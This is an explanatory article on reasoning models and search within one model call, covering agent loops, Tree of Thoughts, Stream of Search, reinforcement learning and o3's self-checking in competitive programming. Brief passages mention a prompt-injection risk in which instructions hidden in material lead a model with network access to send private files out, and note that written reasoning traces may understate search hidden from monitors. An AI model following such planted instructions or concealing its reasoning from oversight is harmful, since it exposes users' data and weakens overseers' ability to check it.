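# Reasoning models and iterative search inside a single model call

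## One model call, an agent loop, and the gap between them

Reasoning models are large language models that write out long reasoning before they answer, in which they plan, try an approach, check it and correct it within one response. A few years ago, developers got similar behaviour from ordinary language models by writing a program that called the model many times, fed the output of one call into the next and decided when to stop. Much of that procedure now happens inside a single model call. An answer can therefore take much more computation, because the reasoning can be many times longer than the answer itself. The change also blurs a distinction that matters in AI safety, between a system that answers a question and one that acts on its own.

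### Tokens, calls and the context window

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as integers. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software converts the prompt (all the text the model receives) into input tokens. The model then produces output tokens one at a time, and software converts them back into text. Each new token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier output, so a model can build on its own notes. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call. Input and output share that window, so long reasoning takes up room that the task might need.

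A model call is one request to a model and the one reply that comes back, whatever happens in between. The provider may run token generation once or many times to produce that reply, and the customer's code can look nearly the same in both cases.

### Loops, workflows and scaffolds

An agent loop is a sequence of model calls. The model receives the task and a list of external tools (software it can invoke), then outputs either a final reply or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. A program carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, so the model can choose its next action based on the result. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that contains no action request.

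Bolin says an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Codex sends the whole history with each model call, so the total text sent grows with the square of the conversation's length. OpenAI reuses the computation for the unchanged opening of the prompt, so the computation needed to run the model grows only roughly linearly. When the history gets too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

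A fixed workflow also makes several model calls, but the programmer sets their order in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* defines a workflow as a system in which predefined code directs the models and tools, and an agent as one in which the model directs its own process. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow called Reflection. One model instance writes a solution, and a second criticises it and then uses the criticism to write a revised solution. The critique and revision follow even if the first solution was right, whereas in an agent loop the model could stop there.

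Both designs need a scaffold, often called a harness, which is the program around a model that decides what the model sees, when to call it and what to do with its output. A scaffold can be little more than a prompt template. It can also include a search procedure, an evaluator that scores partial answers, a memory, and a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code safely). Tree of Thoughts was a more elaborate scaffold. Its controller had the model propose several next steps, scored them, expanded the promising ones, dropped the weak ones and backtracked when a line of reasoning failed.

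### The arrival of reasoning models

*Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training*, an essay by loafengr, describes the period from 2022 to early 2025 as a gradual transfer of control to the model. At first people wrote prompts that got a model to show intermediate steps. Then they built scaffolds that managed those steps from outside. Finally they trained models to manage more of the steps themselves, such as when to keep going on a hard problem, switch strategy after an error, request a tool, or stop. On this account, the budget and all interaction with the world stayed outside the model. A model can learn when to run a Python script, for example, but other software still has to run it.

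The public turning point came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved about 12%. o1's accuracy also kept rising as it used more test-time compute, which is computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. OpenAI produced these figures itself, and it ran o1 at the maximum thinking setting unless it stated otherwise.

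OpenAI hid the reasoning trace from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. Its reasons included competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the trace for signs of manipulation.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and described much more of the method. It first trained a version called R1-Zero with rewards computed by simple rules. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since revised to cover the model) explains that these rewarded correct results, which software checked by matching answers or running code, and the right format. R1-Zero had no human-written examples of reasoning to copy. It reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers began the full model's training with a few thousand examples of readable, conversational thinking. They then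 alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on selected outputs, and in the last round they also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

Reasoning has since become a standard feature, and OpenAI has made it compulsory in its newest models. OpenAI's current developer guide lists a "reasoning effort" setting that runs from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some values. GPT-5.5 still accepts "none", but GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that specifies it. Depending on the problem, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, the units that make up the trace. Customers pay for these tokens at the output rate but don't see them. If a customer sets the output limit too low, the model can use the whole allowance on its trace, and the customer pays for a reply with no visible text. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000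 tokens.

### One repair, four arrangements

Suppose a shop's billing script crashes whenever an order contains a refund. One test in the test suite fails, and somebody wants the script fixed.

The simplest option is a closed call, in which the model only generates text. It doesn't run code, read anything new or start another model. The customer pastes the script and the error message into a request. A reasoning model may work through several explanations in its trace, follow the code line by line, reject a fix that would break something else and then write a corrected version. It chooses these steps itself, and none of them changes anything outside the provider's computers. Because the model hasn't run the test, any claim it makes that the script now works is a prediction. A person has to install the fix, run the test and decide whether to ask again.

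The customer can also send the test with the request and turn on a tool that the provider runs, which makes it a call with hosted tools. OpenAI gives nearly this case as a use for its code interpreter. A model whose code fails to run can keep rewriting and running it until it succeeds, all before the reply. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* describes the company's main developer interface as "an agentic loop" that can call several tools within one request. The model still picks the next step, but the provider's software now executes it and returns a real result. The customer controls only the list of tools and the permissions set beforehand.

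Those permissions determine how much the model can change before the shop sees a reply. In the mildest case, the model alters temporary files in a container, a walled-off computing environment that the provider later deletes. OpenAI also lets customers name internet domains that its hosted shell (a command line on the provider's machines) may contact. It warns that this creates a risk of data theft, because an attacker can hide instructions in material that the model reads, and the model may follow them and send private files out. Microsoft's hosted shell containers have no outbound network access. OpenAI allows outbound access in a related product, the sandboxes behind its hosted agent sessions, unless the customer's template sets another policy. So two requests for a repaired billing script can each return one reply yet give the model very different levels of access.

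In a call with hosted sub-agents, the provider runs several model instances behind the request and merges their work into one reply. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the guide to a beta feature for GPT-5.6 models, suggests using the feature to investigate possible causes of a failure in parallel. For the billing script, a root agent might give one sub-agent the refund arithmetic, another the database query and a third the test itself, in case the test is wrong. The root agent decides how to divide the work, can interrupt a sub-agent or give it more to do, and writes the final answer. Each sub-agent chooses its own steps within its task and may start sub-agents of its own. By default, three sub-agents can be active at once, but OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how many a run creates in total or how many levels of sub-agents it has. They all have the tools that the customer enabled for the request, so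 any of them can change whatever a single model could change in a call with hosted tools.

The customer may also offer functions that run on its own computers, such as one that looks up an order. OpenAI's servers cannot run these functions when a sub-agent calls them. Over an ordinary web connection, the response ends once every agent has finished or is waiting. The customer's application then runs the function and sends the result back in a new request, so the customer is running part of an agent loop itself.

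In the last arrangement, the customer runs the whole loop. Codex CLI, the program Bolin describes, does this on the user's own machine. It carries out the model's tool calls, such as reading the script, editing it and running a test. The model still picks each step, as in the earlier arrangements, but the actions now affect the shop's real files. Bolin notes that the main output of such an agent is often the code it writes or edits on the machine, so the closing message reports changes that have already happened. What the agent can change depends on the sandbox and on the rules for when the program must ask permission, and Codex does not sandbox tools from outside servers that the user has connected. In return, every action passes through software the customer controls, so the customer can log, block or interrupt it, whereas hosted tools run on somebody else's machines.

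The amount of computation does not follow the same order. A closed call could use 30,000 tokens thinking about the refund bug while a customer-run loop finds it in three short rounds. How long a system searches is separate from how much it can affect, though the two were easy to confuse when single calls were short.

### The measured gap

Developers choose agent loops because they expect them to perform better. Anthropic says that agentic systems often take longer and cost more in exchange for better performance, and that their autonomy also lets errors compound. It advises that a well-prepared single call is usually enough for many applications, but gives no figure for how much performance developers give up by stopping at one call.

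The figure one would want is the measured gap, the score of an agent loop minus the score of a non-agentic design on the same tasks, at a stated budget. If S stands for the score and B for the budget,

gap(B) = S(agent loop, B) − S(non-agentic design, B).

The gap between a single model call and an agent loop matters for safety because it measures how much performance is lost by choosing the more cautious design. Someone who does not want an AI system to act before a person has looked can use a system that only proposes actions and leaves people to carry them out. Others may well adopt this design if the gap is small, but if it is large, anyone who keeps to it will get worse results on every task, and competitors who use agent loops will have the better product.

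The gap can be hard to interpret, as some invented numbers show. If a loop repairs 80 of 100 broken programs and a closed call repairs 60, the gap is 20 points. A year later, a reasoning model repairs 75 in one call while the loop still repairs 80, so the gap has fallen to 5. Whether this supports the cautious depends on how "budget" was defined. Li and colleagues measure it in tokens, including a single model's reasoning and answer, or every message in a group of agents. Counting calls instead would treat the new model's 30,000-token trace and the old model's 300-token reply as one call each. And if the new call had the code interpreter switched on, the supposedly non-agentic side of the comparison also contained a loop.

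The older usage took none of this into account, because one call then meant a modest amount of computation and no cycle of trying and checking. OneOffTech's *AI Agents and agentic systems* relays a remark by the AI researcher Andrew Ng about the grey zone around the word "agent". He placed it between prompting a model once, which was clearly not an agent, and an autonomous system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps. A closed call can now contain a long search, and OpenAI's *New tools for building agents*, which launched the company's current interface, advertised "multiple tools and model turns" within a single call.

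People who argue for the cautious design often call the system they want tool-like, meaning that it answers a bounded request and leaves people to choose and carry out actions. (The term doesn't refer to whether the system uses external tools.) When agentic and non-agentic designs compete on cost, it is unclear whether a call that searches internally still counts as tool-like. A smaller measured gap between the designs could mean that the search has become cheaper, or only that it has moved inside the model.

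## How a reasoning model searches within one response

In the game of 24, a player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4 = 24. The game is small enough that a person can follow a whole search by hand, and researchers have used it and closely related games for years to study how language models search.

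A player makes three moves, each of which replaces two numbers with one. The first move has six possible pairs and six operations per pair, since the order matters in subtraction and division. That makes 36 first moves. Three numbers are then left, which form three pairs and allow 18 moves, and the last pair allows 6. The number of possible sequences is at most

36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888.

The number of distinct sequences is lower, because the two 8s are interchangeable and some moves would divide by zero. Researchers also count in other ways. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) allow four operations per pair and get 1,152. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) gives 1,536, which is 24 orders of the numbers times 64 choices of operators. An ordinary program could try every sequence almost instantly. A language model has a harder time,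 because it writes from left to right and a bad first move makes the rest of the sequence fail.

### Tree of Thoughts: the search outside the model

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by giving the search to a program that called GPT-4 many times. For the puzzle above, the program would first give the model 4, 7, 8, 8 and request possible next steps. The model might return 7 − 4 = 3 (leaving 3, 8, 8), 8 + 8 = 16 (leaving 4, 7, 16), 8 × 8 = 64 (leaving 4, 7, 64), 8 / 8 = 1 (leaving 1, 4, 7) and a few more.

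Next the program prompts the model three times to rate each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The set 1, 4, 7 should be rated "sure", because 7 − 1 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24. The model might rate 4, 7, 64 "impossible" because 64 is too big. The set 3, 8, 8 cannot make 24 using all three numbers, but a model could easily rate it "maybe" because 3 × 8 = 24. That mistake does little harm, since the ratings only have to be roughly right for the search to work.

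The program keeps the five best sets and repeats the procedure for the second and third moves. Each call gives GPT-4 only the remaining numbers and one small question about them, while the program stores the candidates and selects which ones to pursue.

Yao and colleagues tried this on 100 fairly hard puzzles in May 2023 and compared it with simpler ways of using the same model.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
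|---|---|
| One direct answer | 7.3% |
| One answer with written steps | 4.0% |
| Most common answer among 100 with written steps | 9.0% |
| 100 answers with written steps, at least one correct | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate per move | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates per move | 74% |

About 60% of the single attempts with written steps had already failed after the first move. Reaching 49% requires someone to pick the correct answer out of 100 attempts, which is easy in this game because anyone can check the arithmetic. With Tree of Thoughts, GPT-4 solved about 50% more puzzles than with 100 separate attempts and generated slightly less text (about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 6,700).

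The search needed a capable model to suggest moves. When the weaker GPT-3.5 both proposed and rated moves, the success rate was 19%. It rose to 64% when GPT-4 proposed moves and GPT-3.5 rated them, but only to 31% when the roles were swapped. On small crosswords, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 20% when the search could not return to an earlier state.

### The same search written as one text

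A model can also write the whole search down in a single response. An invented trace for the same puzzle might look like this:

```
Start: 4, 7, 8, 8. Target: 24.
Try 7 − 4 = 3. Left: 3, 8, 8.
   3 × 8 = 24, but that leaves 8 and 24.
   24 + 8 = 32, 24 − 8 = 16. No.
   8 + 8 = 16. Left: 3, 16. 48, 19, 13. No.
   Looks dead. Back to 4, 7, 8, 8.
Try 8 + 8 = 16. Left: 4, 7, 16.
   16 − 4 = 12. Left: 7, 12. 19, 5, 84. No.
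   16 + 7 = 23. Left: 4, 23. 27, 19, 92. No.
   Back to 4, 7, 8, 8.
Try 8 / 8 = 1. Left: 1, 4, 7.
   4 + 7 = 11. Left: 1, 11. 12, 10, 11. No.
   7 − 1 = 6. Left: 4, 6. 4 × 6 = 24. Yes.
Check: (7 − 8/8) × 4 = 24. Used 4, 7, 8, 8 once each.
```

The lines that begin with "Try" do what the proposing calls did, and "Looks dead" replaces the rating and pruning. The model cannot erase anything, so it backtracks by writing the old numbers again ("Back to 4, 7, 8, 8") and continuing from there. The dead ends stay in the context window, so the model can use them to avoid repeating a failed move. The separate calls in Tree of Thoughts did not include such a record.

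Searching within a single text is also more prone to errors. If the model wrote 16 + 7 = 24 in the second branch, it might build a false solution on that mistake. The final check might not catch it, because the same model generates the check.

Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm of Thoughts*, got GPT-4 to write out its search in a single response a year before reasoning models came out. Their prompt contained five searches they had written out for other puzzles, including the failed branches. GPT-4 then searched in the same style and solved 71% of the puzzles with one call each. In their comparison, Tree of Thoughts solved 69%. It used an average of 109.1 calls per puzzle according to their results table, although they put the number at several hundred in the text.

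GPT-4 generated about 1,000 tokens when it searched within a single response, compared with about 5,500 under Tree of Thoughts. On 9% of the puzzles, the model ran out of tokens before it found a solution. On another 3%, it found a solution but kept searching without reporting it.

Sel and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 on 900 examples. Examples with only the clean steps to a solution raised its success rate from 3% to 12%, while examples with the full search raised it to 63%. Most of the larger gain seems to have come from including the dead ends.

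### Stream of Search: training on the mistakes

Most text that language models learn from contains finished work without the failed attempts. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether this matters by training two small models from scratch on Countdown, a version of the game of 24 in which the target varies. Their puzzles had four starting numbers and targets from 10 to 100.

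The researchers wrote 12 conventional search programs and ran them on 500,000 puzzles. Some programs searched breadth-first, comparing several moves at one level before going deeper, while others searched depth-first, following one line to its end before backing up. All of them used rough rules of thumb to decide which numbers looked promising. The searches reached a solution only about 57% of the time. The researchers then wrote out each search, including the unsuccessful ones, as a single string of text and trained a 250-million-parameter model on the strings. They trained a second model on the same puzzles, but with only a correct, direct solution to each.

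In one example, the task is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The direct solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. The written-out search starts with five subtractions that aren't part of that solution. It gives each result a numbered label, and a line such as "Moving to Node #0,4" switches the search to another branch. Because the labels and the remaining numbers are in the text, the model can learn to keep track of the search tree without a separate program to store it.

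The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new puzzles, about twice the 25.73% solved by the model trained on direct solutions, even though its training data included only 285,000 correct solutions, compared with 500,000 for the other model. The search-trained model did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from. Unlike them, it had to work out the result of every move itself, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search.

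Gandhi and colleagues then improved the model with its own output. In one method, they had it produce 100,000 correct searches, trained the original model on those, and repeated the process three times. In the other, they used reinforcement learning with a reward based on correctness and length. The first method improved results on new puzzles by about 5 percentage points, and the second by about 6.

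The researchers also tested the improved models on two sets of harder puzzles. The models solved about 36% of 10,000 puzzles that had gone unsolved when the researchers made the training data, but another of the 12 programs might have solved many of these. The models solved about 4% of the puzzles that none of the 12 programs could solve.

### How reinforcement learning rewards backtracking

Nobody has to write example searches for a model that already backs up now and then. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can strengthen the habit, as it did in DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the goal of this training as a formula:

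J(θ) = E[V(x, y)].

Here θ is the model's adjustable numbers, x is a problem, and y is everything the model writes in response. V is an automatic checker's score, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. E means the average over many problems and responses. Training changes θ to raise the average of V.

In one round of training on the puzzle, the model might write eight traces for 4, 7, 8, 8. The checker tests only the final expressions and finds that two of them use the right numbers and equal 24. Those two traces get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. A common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then subtracts that average from each trace's reward, which gives +0.75 for the correct traces and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Many versions also rescale these figures. The software then adjusts the model so that every token in a correct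 trace becomes more probable in its place and every token in a wrong trace becomes less probable.

Training can make backtracking more common even though the checker never rewards it directly. Suppose the model backtracks in half of its traces, and those traces succeed 40% of the time while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average reward is again 0.25. Traces with backtracking score 0.15 above that on average and the rest score 0.15 below, so over many rounds the model learns to write "Back to 4, 7, 8, 8" more often. Checking becomes more common for the same reason, since a model that recomputes its expression before answering will sometimes catch an unused 8 and so give fewer wrong answers.

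This also explains some oddities of the traces. A successful trace may contain pointless steps, and the adjustment strengthens them along with the useful ones. Training doesn't discourage long traces unless the developers penalize length in the reward, as Gandhi and colleagues did. A lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning. If all eight traces fail, each one's reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that puzzle. The model can therefore learn only from successes it already has some chance of producing, and the dispute about this kind of training starts from that limit.

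### New ability or fewer tries

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k. A problem counts as solved at pass@k if at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is therefore the ordinary success rate with a single attempt. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts (its pass@1) has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). Suppose training raises the model's pass@1 from 2% to 60% on one problem and lowers it from 2% to zero on another. Its average pass@1 over the two problems rises from 2% to 30%, but its average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second problem.

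Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after reinforcement learning. (The starting models were base models for mathematics, but those for programming and images had already had some training in following instructions.) The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On a mathematics benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

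Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems to check whether the base models had guessed some of them. They found at least one response with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 school-level problems that the base model rarely got right, and for 5 of 6 AIME problems. The base model's correct responses to the hardest AIME problems were often long and went back over their own steps, so at least some of the reflective behaviour was there before the reinforcement learning. The results were similar for programming, which is a stronger test because a guessed program will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

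The researchers conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding what it could already find. But they say distillation, which trains a small model on the reasoning traces of a stronger one, can add something new. In their comparison, the distilled model outperformed its base model at every k.

Yue and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that the trained model's reasoning was already in the base model. They measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's responses, but only for two AIME problems with 16 responses each. Their main experiments used open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they leave open whether much more training would change the result. Increasing the number of responses per problem from 8 to 32 during training helped a little at high k, but the base model still ended up ahead.

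Qin and colleagues reported results that fit both sides. They applied reinforcement learning to two small Countdown models. One had learned only direct solutions, and it behaved much as Yue and colleagues would predict. After reinforcement learning, it solved about two in five new puzzles on the first attempt, but it could already solve all of those within 64 attempts before the training. Its answers also became so similar that further attempts helped little.

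The other model had learned to backtrack from depth-first searches. Reinforcement learning improved it at every search length the researchers allowed. It then solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, compared with 57% for the search program that had produced its training examples, and its search order became less like the program's. This is good evidence that a model can learn better ways to search than the ones its developers showed it, even on puzzles it has already seen. It doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, because beating the search program is different from beating the model as it was before reinforcement learning when that earlier model gets hundreds of attempts. The 4% that Gandhi and colleagues reported doesn't refute them either, for the same reason.

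The disagreement has continued into 2026. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) asserts for one form of the training what Yue and colleagues deny for the current methods. (A curriculum, in machine learning, is a planned order of training problems, usually from easy to hard.)

For someone who sends a model one request, the dispute matters less than it may seem. A pass@256 of 99% is useful only if the user can recognise the good answer among the 256, and many tasks offer no way to do that. If training raises a model's success rate from one in 50 attempts to more than half, that is a large gain wherever the ability came from. Each model had the same limit of 16,384 tokens per response before and after training, so the higher pass@1 did not come from a larger allowance. On Yue and colleagues' reading, the developer has done much of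 the search in advance, during training, so the customer needs fewer attempts.

### One long search against many short ones

The doubling in Stream of Search came from comparing models that used unequal amounts of computation. The searching model could generate thousands of tokens of attempts, while the other model wrote one solution and stopped. Qin and colleagues tested what happens when both kinds of model get the same amount of computation, training each kind from scratch on Countdown and on hard Sudoku puzzles.

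The backtracking models learned from written-out depth-first searches and wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens per puzzle. The direct models learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts at each puzzle, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. The researchers compared the two approaches by estimated arithmetic operations rather than tokens. This measure puts long traces at a disadvantage, because a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. One trace of 4,000 tokens involves about 8 million such comparisons, while ten traces of 400 tokens involve about 0.8 million in total.

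On Countdown, the direct model with many attempts won at every budget. On Sudoku, the backtracking model won.

Qin and colleagues attribute this mainly to search depth. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes only three moves, so starting again loses almost no work. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. If a model goes wrong at the fortieth, returning to the mistake lets it keep the 39 cells it has already filled correctly instead of solving them again.

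They tested this explanation by changing the games. First they joined two Countdown puzzles, so that the player had to reach an intermediate target before the final one. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets the backtracking model overtook it. Then they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, and the backtracking model's lead shrank. The Sudoku result held for their 38-million-parameter models but was unclear for smaller ones.

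Depth probably explains only part of the difference, because the search program that generated the backtracking models' training examples solved about 98% of the Sudokus but only 57% of the Countdown puzzles. The Countdown model copied the program closely, including the order of its mistakes, and making the model larger did not help. The direct model had no poor search to copy and solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts.

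The written searches were also wordier than necessary. When the researchers cut one intermediate step from the examples, so that the backtracking model had to do it without writing it down, that model nearly matched the direct one on Countdown.

A large reasoning model may avoid some of these handicaps, since it learns much of its searching through rewards and does not have to imitate one fixed program. The models here had at most 144 million parameters and were trained only on their game. The comparison also gave separate attempts an advantage, because a finished Countdown or Sudoku solution is trivial to check. With the billing script from the previous section, somebody would have to run the failing test on every proposed fix. Depth seems likely to matter for large models too. One trace that can go back works better when a problem needs a long chain of dependent steps, though several fresh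 attempts may work better if the problem is short and easy to check.

### Search in hidden states

All the searches described so far leave a written record. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, looked for search in a model that writes no intermediate text. The model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters. It turns a question into a hidden state, a large array of numbers, and passes this state repeatedly through the same four layers before answering. Because its developers varied the number of passes during training, the final layers can convert the state after any pass into the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

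Cui and Ye ran 30 passes on each of 260 four-choice questions and recorded the probability of each option after every pass. On a question about how starfish are classified, the model first gave the four options about equal probability, then favored "fish", and later switched to "echinoderm", the correct answer. Cui and Ye counted a change as backtracking if one option led for at least three passes, another then led for at least three, and the model ended on the second.

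This happened in 32% of instances, and accuracy in those instances was 34% higher than in the rest. Cui and Ye don't state whether that means a relative increase or percentage points. The model ended on the correct answer in 52% of its backtracking events, so a 34-point gap would put accuracy in the other instances at about 18%. That is worse than guessing among four options, so a relative increase is more likely.

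The changes did not look random. In 72% of the events, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as "fish" is to "starfish". On harder questions, where the wrong options were plausible, the model's probabilities also kept shifting for 54% more passes than on questions with absurd wrong options.

The accuracy figure doesn't show that switching approaches made the model more accurate. Cui and Ye compared instances in which the model switched with instances in which it didn't, and the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways. To measure the effect, they would have had to prevent some switches and see how many answers went wrong.

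Search is also much easier in multiple choice than in the game of 24. The question supplies the four candidates, so the model only has to move probability from one to another. In the game of 24, it has to construct the candidates, keep track of which numbers are left and return to an earlier position after a failure. A shift from "fish" to "echinoderm" requires none of this, and may be more like revising an answer than searching a tree.

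The evidence applies even less directly to large commercial models. Cui and Ye say that nobody has tested whether the same behaviour appears in larger models of this type, in open-ended tasks or in models without a loop. Most language models have no loop and have not learned to answer from their intermediate states, so researchers cannot read those states in the same exact way. Cui and Ye suggest that a written reasoning trace may be an incomplete account of a search that happens in the hidden states. If that were true of large models, the number of reasoning tokens would understate how much searching happens in a call.

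## From hand-built selection to self-checking: competitive programming

Competitive programming is the clearest example of a model taking over a search procedure that engineers had built around it. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares o1, o1-ioi and o3. In 2024, o1-ioi relied on an elaborate program to choose which of its answers to submit. Its successor, o3, scored higher without that program. Newer systems have since passed both scores, but the paper describes the two set-ups in enough detail to show which tasks moved into the model and which stayed outside.

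The contest was the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual competition for high school students. Contestants get six problems over two five-hour days and write programs that must pass hidden tests within limits on time and memory. Each problem carries up to 100 points, divided among subtasks, many of which are easier versions of the full problem. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem, and the best result on each subtask counts.

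A model can write thousands of programs in that time, so the hard part is choosing the 50. The same problem limits the usefulness of a high pass@k. AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2, two earlier systems from DeepMind, generated up to a million candidates per problem and used hand-written rules to pick ten.

### The o1-ioi pipeline

OpenAI trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on hard programming problems. The resulting model, o1-ioi, could write and run C++ programs while it reasoned. OpenAI then built a selection pipeline for it.

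The engineers made a separate version of each problem for every subtask by deleting the information about the other subtasks. For each version, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. (In one passage the paper gives 10,000 per problem instead.)

To compare these programs, the pipeline needed test inputs. The model wrote generators, which are small programs that produce random inputs, and validators, which check whether an input obeys the rules of the subtask, such as a limit on the length of a list. Validators can be wrong too, so the pipeline accepted an input if it passed at least 75% of them. It collected 256 inputs per subtask.

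The pipeline ran the candidates on all 256 inputs and put programs in the same cluster only if their outputs matched every time. Programs in one cluster probably do the same thing, even if their code looks different. If one fails in the contest, the others probably will too, so it makes sense to try another cluster.

To rank the clusters, the pipeline first scored each program using a learned estimate of its quality, any errors it made on the generated inputs, and whether it failed the public tests, the sample cases that come with the problem. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each program already submitted from it. OpenAI set the weights by simulating the whole submission process on problems from earlier olympiads.

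Finally, the pipeline submitted up to 50 programs per problem, rotating among the subtasks and starting with the hardest. It dropped a subtask once a program earned full marks on it. If a harder subtask included a solved one, the pipeline discarded any candidate whose outputs differed from the successful program's on the solved subtask's inputs.

At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 random candidates per problem would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The selection pipeline therefore gained 57 points over random submission, while perfect selection would have gained about 206. The model could already write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the pipeline usually failed to select them.

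OpenAI also simulated contests on CodeForces, a website where programmers compete for a rating similar to the Elo rating in chess. A programmer rated 400 points above another has roughly ten-to-one odds of finishing ahead.

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi alone | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
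| o1-ioi with the full selection strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The full strategy added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating, including 285 from the public-test filter. The generated inputs, clusters and learned scores together added the other 122. A model that can run code could apply the filter itself before submitting an answer.

### How o3 checked its own programs

OpenAI trained o3 with much more reinforcement learning and didn't use subtask versions or clusters. After the olympiad, OpenAI tested a version of o3 on the same six problems with the same limit of 50 submissions. It scored 395.64, above the gold threshold.

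According to OpenAI, during training o3 developed its own ways of checking its programs. It ran them on the public tests and revised them when they failed. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second, simpler program that tried every possibility. This brute-force program is too slow to pass the contest's larger tests, but it is much easier to get right. o3 ran both programs on small inputs and compared the answers.

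The paper includes one of these checks, for a problem about strings. o3 generated ten random strings of "a" and "b", none longer than four letters. For each string, the brute-force program listed every answer, and o3 compared the first, a middle and the last with the output of its fast program. All of them matched, and the check printed "random small tests passed".

This check serves part of the same purpose as the o1-ioi pipeline, which also ran programs on generated inputs and compared their outputs. But apart from the public tests, the pipeline had no correct answers to check candidates against, so it could only compare them with one another. The brute-force program supplies correct answers while o3 is still working, so o3 can repair a faulty program, whereas the pipeline could only rank it lower.

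Testing on four-letter strings can't show that a program is too slow for a string of a million letters, or that a number overflows on large inputs. And if o3 has misread the problem, both of its programs may contain the same mistake and give the same wrong answer. OpenAI says only that the habit "partially implements" the hand-designed strategy. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the habit in the same way as backtracking in the game of 24.

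### How much of the outside search went away

For each olympiad problem, OpenAI drew 1,024 samples from o3 and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. This rule is far simpler than the old pipeline and uses no knowledge of programming, but software outside the model still chose among separate attempts. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's conclusion that o3's learned techniques "eliminated the need" for the hand-engineered clustering and selection.

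An appendix to the paper shows that the CodeForces rating depended even more on outside selection. OpenAI sampled 1,162 programs per problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and allowed ten submissions. On problem 1916 E, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random picks would have had a 5% chance of including a correct program, but the scoring function ranked a correct one first.

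The appendix lists every problem in the 12 simulated contests, so it is possible to estimate how much the ranking mattered. o3 solved 73 problems, and on 62 of them ten random picks would have succeeded more often than not. On another 17 problems, random picks had some chance of success, but no more than 40%. They would be expected to solve about two of those 17, while o3 solved 11 with the ranking. The ranking therefore made little difference on most problems but a large difference on the hard ones. Because contestants near the top gain most of their advantage on hard problems, the rating of 2724 reflects the ranker as well as o3.

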